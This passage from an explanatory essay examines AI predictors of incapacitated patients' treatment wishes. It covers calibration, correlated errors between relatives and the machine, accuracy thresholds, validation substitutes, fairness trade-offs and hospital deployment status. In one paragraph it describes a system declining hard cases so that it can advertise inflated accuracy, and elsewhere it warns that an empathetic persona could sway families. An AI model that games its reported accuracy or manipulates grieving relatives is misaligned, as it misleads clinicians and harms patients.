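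To confirm a model's stated probability of 30% to within about five percentage points, researchers would need roughly 320 people to whom the model had assigned that probability, and similar numbers at other levels. Thiha's test had 12 patients, far too few to show whether the model's probabilities could be trusted.

### What it means when the machine and a relative agree

The father's daughter might feel more confident if the machine reached the same conclusion as she did. How much more confident she should be depends on whether she and the machine tend to make the same mistakes.

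Suppose she and the machine are each right 70% of the time, whichever choice the father would make, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Starting from even odds, there are three possible results:

- Both are right in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases.
- Both are wrong in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases.
- They disagree in the remaining 42%.

They agree in 58% of cases, and when they do, they are right about 84% of the time (49 ÷ 58). When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. If the family followed every agreement and tossed a coin over every disagreement, it would still be right only 70% of the time. The second opinion helps by showing which answers deserve more trust. A third opinion could raise the total. If the son were also right 70% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, the majority would be right 78% of the time.

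Before considering any predictions, it is often wrong to assume that a patient is equally likely to want or refuse treatment. If 70% of similar men would want the treatment, and the daughter and the machine both predict that the father would refuse, the chance that he would refuse is 70%, not the 84% calculated from even odds. That leaves a 30% chance that he would want treatment, so under the 4-to-1 weights the doctors should still continue.

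The daughter and the machine are also likely to make related mistakes. She may have supplied some of its information, such as how religious her father was. Both may have taken a remark he made to please his family as his real view, or may fall back on what most people want when they know little about him. If shared causes made them right or wrong together in half of all cases, they would agree 79% of the time but be right in only 75% of those agreements. If the machine only repeated what she had told it, their agreement would be no further evidence of what he wanted.

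A hospital can avoid one cause of shared mistakes by asking the daughter to write down her own answer and reasons before she sees the prediction. Using several AI models would help less than it seems if developers trained them on much the same text.

### How much better than relatives

In 2024, Earp and colleagues wrote that a personalised predictor would only have to be "somewhat more accurate" than surrogates to be useful. Ballantyne and Style object that this ignores the cost of protecting and governing the data, regulating the system, training staff, and getting people to spend time creating a digital twin. Earp and colleagues answer that each extra use might cost little once the system existed, and that companies will develop simulations of individual people for other purposes anyway. They add that a small gain in accuracy could help many patients because incapacity is common. They accept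 that nobody has yet done a formal cost-benefit analysis, and say they would welcome one.

Biller-Andorno and colleagues set their higher bar for a predictor used to challenge relatives or settle their disputes, so the two sides partly have different uses in mind. Funer and Hempeler describe three roles that Rid and Wendler considered for a predictor. It could aid discussion, serve as a "weak default" that doctors follow unless a surrogate objects, or serve as a "strong default" that they follow unless there is a compelling reason to think the prediction conflicts with the patient's values.

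A predictor used to aid discussion only has to add something the family did not know, which it could do without being more accurate than they are. One used as a weak default needs to be more reliable than that, because an exhausted or intimidated relative may not object. The demand that a predictor be clearly more accurate than the family is most convincing for a strong default, which would often override them.

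Predicting more accurately than relatives do would not be enough to justify acting on a machine's prediction. Suppose the machine answers only yes or no and is equally accurate for people who would accept treatment and people who would refuse it. The threshold rule then gives the accuracy it would need before its prediction of refusal could by itself justify withholding treatment.

| Harm of wrongful withholding compared with unwanted treatment | If 50% of similar people want treatment | If 65% of similar people want treatment |
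|---|---|---|
| Equal | Above 50% | Above 65% |
| Twice as bad | Above 67% | Above 79% |
| Four times as bad | Above 80% | Above 88% |

About 65% of the older Swiss adults in the national survey wanted resuscitation. If wrongly withholding it is four times as bad as wrongly giving it, a predictor that is equally accurate for people who do and don't want it would need about 88% accuracy to match resuscitating everyone. The 81.7% accuracy from Thiha's test would fall short, even if it carried over to this decision. However, a predictor that gives each person a separate probability could have modest average accuracy and still be reliable for a few people to whom it gives high probabilities. A hospital would need to know how often it gave such high probabilities, and how often those predictions were right.

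By the same calculation, if a typical relative is right 68% of the time and reports that the patient would refuse, there is still about a 47% chance that the patient would want treatment. A doctor who applied the 4-to-1 rule strictly would therefore overrule many families. Most doctors don't overrule them, perhaps because they think unwanted treatment is worse than the ratio implies, or because a daughter who remembers a clear conversation with her father is much more reliable than the average relative. Families may also have some authority of their own, in which case the daughter's answer is more than evidence of what her father would want.

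### Checking an answer that nobody can confirm

The patients who most need a prediction cannot tell anyone whether it was right, and if doctors stop a patient's ventilator and the patient dies, nobody will ever find out.

Adjusting the machine in response to complaints would also be dangerous. Suppose doctors follow its advice and withhold treatment from 200 patients, 60 of whom would have wanted it. Hardly any of the 60 will survive to object. Some patients who did receive treatment will survive and say that they would rather have died. The hospital would hear about unwanted treatment but almost never about treatment wrongly withheld, and adjusting the machine to reduce complaints would make it recommend withholding treatment more often.

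Relatives' judgement is just as hard to check, so Earp and colleagues would compare the methods using the best substitutes available. They suggest three.

One of the three methods is the imagined-illness test, which researchers have long used to test relatives and which *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* used for decisions about resuscitation. Only this method could easily provide the hundreds of answers needed to check calibration. Researchers could improve it by explaining the odds and asking people again later, but a high score would still show only that the machine can predict considered answers to a questionnaire.

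A closer substitute is to question people shortly before they lose capacity. Some will be known to be at risk, and others will turn out later to have answered just in time. Patients waiting for major heart surgery would be a good group, because a few of them will need long periods on a ventilator. Before his operation three years ago, the father could have answered questions about prolonged ventilation, and a researcher could have compared his answers with a prediction made from his earlier records. The researcher would have to keep notes of those conversations out of the machine's data, or it might find the answers there instead of predicting them.

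These patients know more about serious illness than healthy volunteers, and the questions are real to them. But they may be frightened, in pain or short of breath, so their answers could differ from what they usually want. They also do not represent people who collapse without warning.

The remaining substitute is to ask people who recover. Only they have been through the situation, but they are a selected group because doctors had to treat them and they had to survive. Their views may also have changed. Rebecca Weintraub Brendel points out in Harvard Gazette (2025) that some people report a better quality of life a year after a devastating injury than before it. Asking the father what he would have said before the illness would help only if the outcome had not affected his memory.

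None of the three tests is convincing alone. If a predictor did well on all of them, its remaining errors would have to be ones that all three tests miss, which is less likely than one test missing them.

Researchers could also look at what happens when families use predictions. Funer and Hempeler mention two possible measures: whether care matches patients' goals more often and whether people regret their decisions less. The first is hard to measure because someone has to know what the goals were. Regret is easier to measure but could be misleading. A son might regret his decision less because a machine agreed with him, even if the machine was wrong.

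### Groups with different errors

A predictor that is accurate overall may still be much less accurate for some groups of patients. Ahmad notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have DNR orders, and attributes this to historical mistrust and cultural differences in what people want. A program trained on hospital records could not distinguish between these reasons. If no one had discussed resuscitation with a patient, the program could wrongly count the absence of an order as a wish to receive treatment.

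One common fairness standard would require the machine to recommend DNR orders at the same rate in every group. Ahmad warns that this could erase real differences in values. But his list of possible audit measures includes keeping the gap in outcomes between groups below 5%, which fits poorly with that warning unless a larger gap is only a reason to investigate.

Another standard requires equal error rates, which can conflict with calibration. For example, suppose a perfectly calibrated machine gives each patient either a 90% or a 30% chance of wanting treatment, and predicts refusal for those given 30%.

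| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given 90% | 50 | 80 |
| Patients given 30% | 50 | 20 |
| Patients who want treatment | 60 | 78 |
| Of those, wrongly predicted to refuse | 15 (25%) | 6 (8%) |

A patient who wants treatment is three times as likely to be misjudged if they are in group A, even though every probability is correct. Changing the probabilities to equalise the error rates would make some of the probabilities incorrect. It would be better to collect better information about people in group A, so that the machine could tell apart those who want treatment and those who don't.

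Ahmad suggests that a DNR note should record who started the conversation, which language they used and whether an interpreter or relatives were present. An auditor could then tell a considered refusal from a hurried exchange that the patient may not have understood. He also wants audits to cover combinations of characteristics, such as older Black women. If each check needs about 320 people at one level of probability, few hospitals could run these checks alone, so they would have to pool their results.

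### When a predictor should decline to answer

A predictor should not present a guess about similar people as knowledge of the patient. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* warns that a personalised predictor with no relevant evidence will still produce something plausible. If the father's emails were all about trains, the system should report that it found nothing about his treatment wishes. It could then give the figure for similar men, labelled as such.

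There are other good reasons to withhold a prediction. It might change when someone rewords the question. The evidence might be so old that the system presents outdated values as current ones, which Ahmad calls the "frozen self" error. Or nobody might have tested the system on that kind of decision. A predictor built for severe brain injury, such as the one Ferrario and colleagues propose, should not answer a question about dialysis.

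Under the 4-to-1 weights, the expected harms of treating and withholding treatment are equal at a probability of 20%, so a reliable 50% clearly favours treatment. Reporting the probability and its uncertainty would be more useful to the family than having the machine give no answer whenever the figure is near 50%.

A system can also look more accurate by declining to answer hard cases. If it answered only the 40 easiest cases out of 100 and got 36 right, its developer could advertise 90% accuracy. Hospitals should ask for both the accuracy and the share of cases answered, and check whether the unanswered cases mostly involve people who write little, speak another language or rarely see a doctor.

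### Families under strain

Even a carefully worded probability could have too much influence on people who have barely slept for ten days. Rahimzadeh worries that relatives who disagree with a prediction may feel they have to prove it wrong. Earp and colleagues reply that doctors already expect families to give reasons, and that families could get counselling on what the prediction means.

They also think a predictor could help someone who has always deferred to an authoritarian parent and must suddenly make decisions for that parent. It might reassure them that the decision reflects the parent's wishes. But someone used to obeying a parent might be the least able to question a machine that appeared to speak for that parent. Ahmad warns that an empathetic tone could unintentionally sway a family, and sees this as a reason not to give such systems a human persona.

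The little evidence on how surrogates use a model's predictions comes from people who were not at a bedside. Surrogates in Thiha's test seem to have given the model too little weight. Distressed relatives might give it too much, or might ignore a prediction they could not bear. Researchers could study this more safely with patients who can still make their own decisions, and with those patients' relatives. If everyone consented to the possibility of wrong predictions, researchers could show some relatives a wrong one and count how many followed it. A helpful system would change relatives' answers much more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

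The prediction should also be worded so that a family doesn't read a probability as an instruction. "He would refuse the ventilator" and "there is a 30% chance that he would want the ventilator" can come from the same output, but a tired family would be much more likely to stop treatment after reading the first. They might do better with "about three in ten men like your father would want to continue", followed by the evidence.

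### Whether any hospital uses one

Ahmad wrote in October 2025 that no one had deployed an AI surrogate in clinical practice, because of ethical and technical limitations. In March 2026, Funer and Hempeler described only initial feasibility studies. A month later, Earp and colleagues reported that they were still developing a detailed prototype of their personalised predictor and had not formally tested one. No report of a hospital using such a system for real decisions seems to have appeared since.

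Ahmad's project at Harborview was also at the conceptual stage in 2025. UW Bothell's profile *Creating digital familial bonds after life* describes him as a research fellow in Harborview's surgery department who is looking at how AI could help determine which patients with life-threatening conditions will survive, which is a separate task from predicting their wishes. Ahmad writes that hospitals should not use such systems if they prove unsafe or incompatible with human dignity.

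Tools that predict death are further along, partly because they are easier to check. Haimovich, Erion-Barner and colleagues (2026), in *Improving End-of-Life Screening in the Emergency Department With Collaborative Artificial Intelligence*, compared how well doctors, an AI model, and the two combined predicted which older emergency patients would die within six months. The researchers could check the predictions by finding out who had died six months later. A hospital could check a preference predictor in a similar way by running it silently at first. It would store predictions about patients before planned heart surgery, keep them hidden from the treating doctors, and compare them with what the patients said they wanted.
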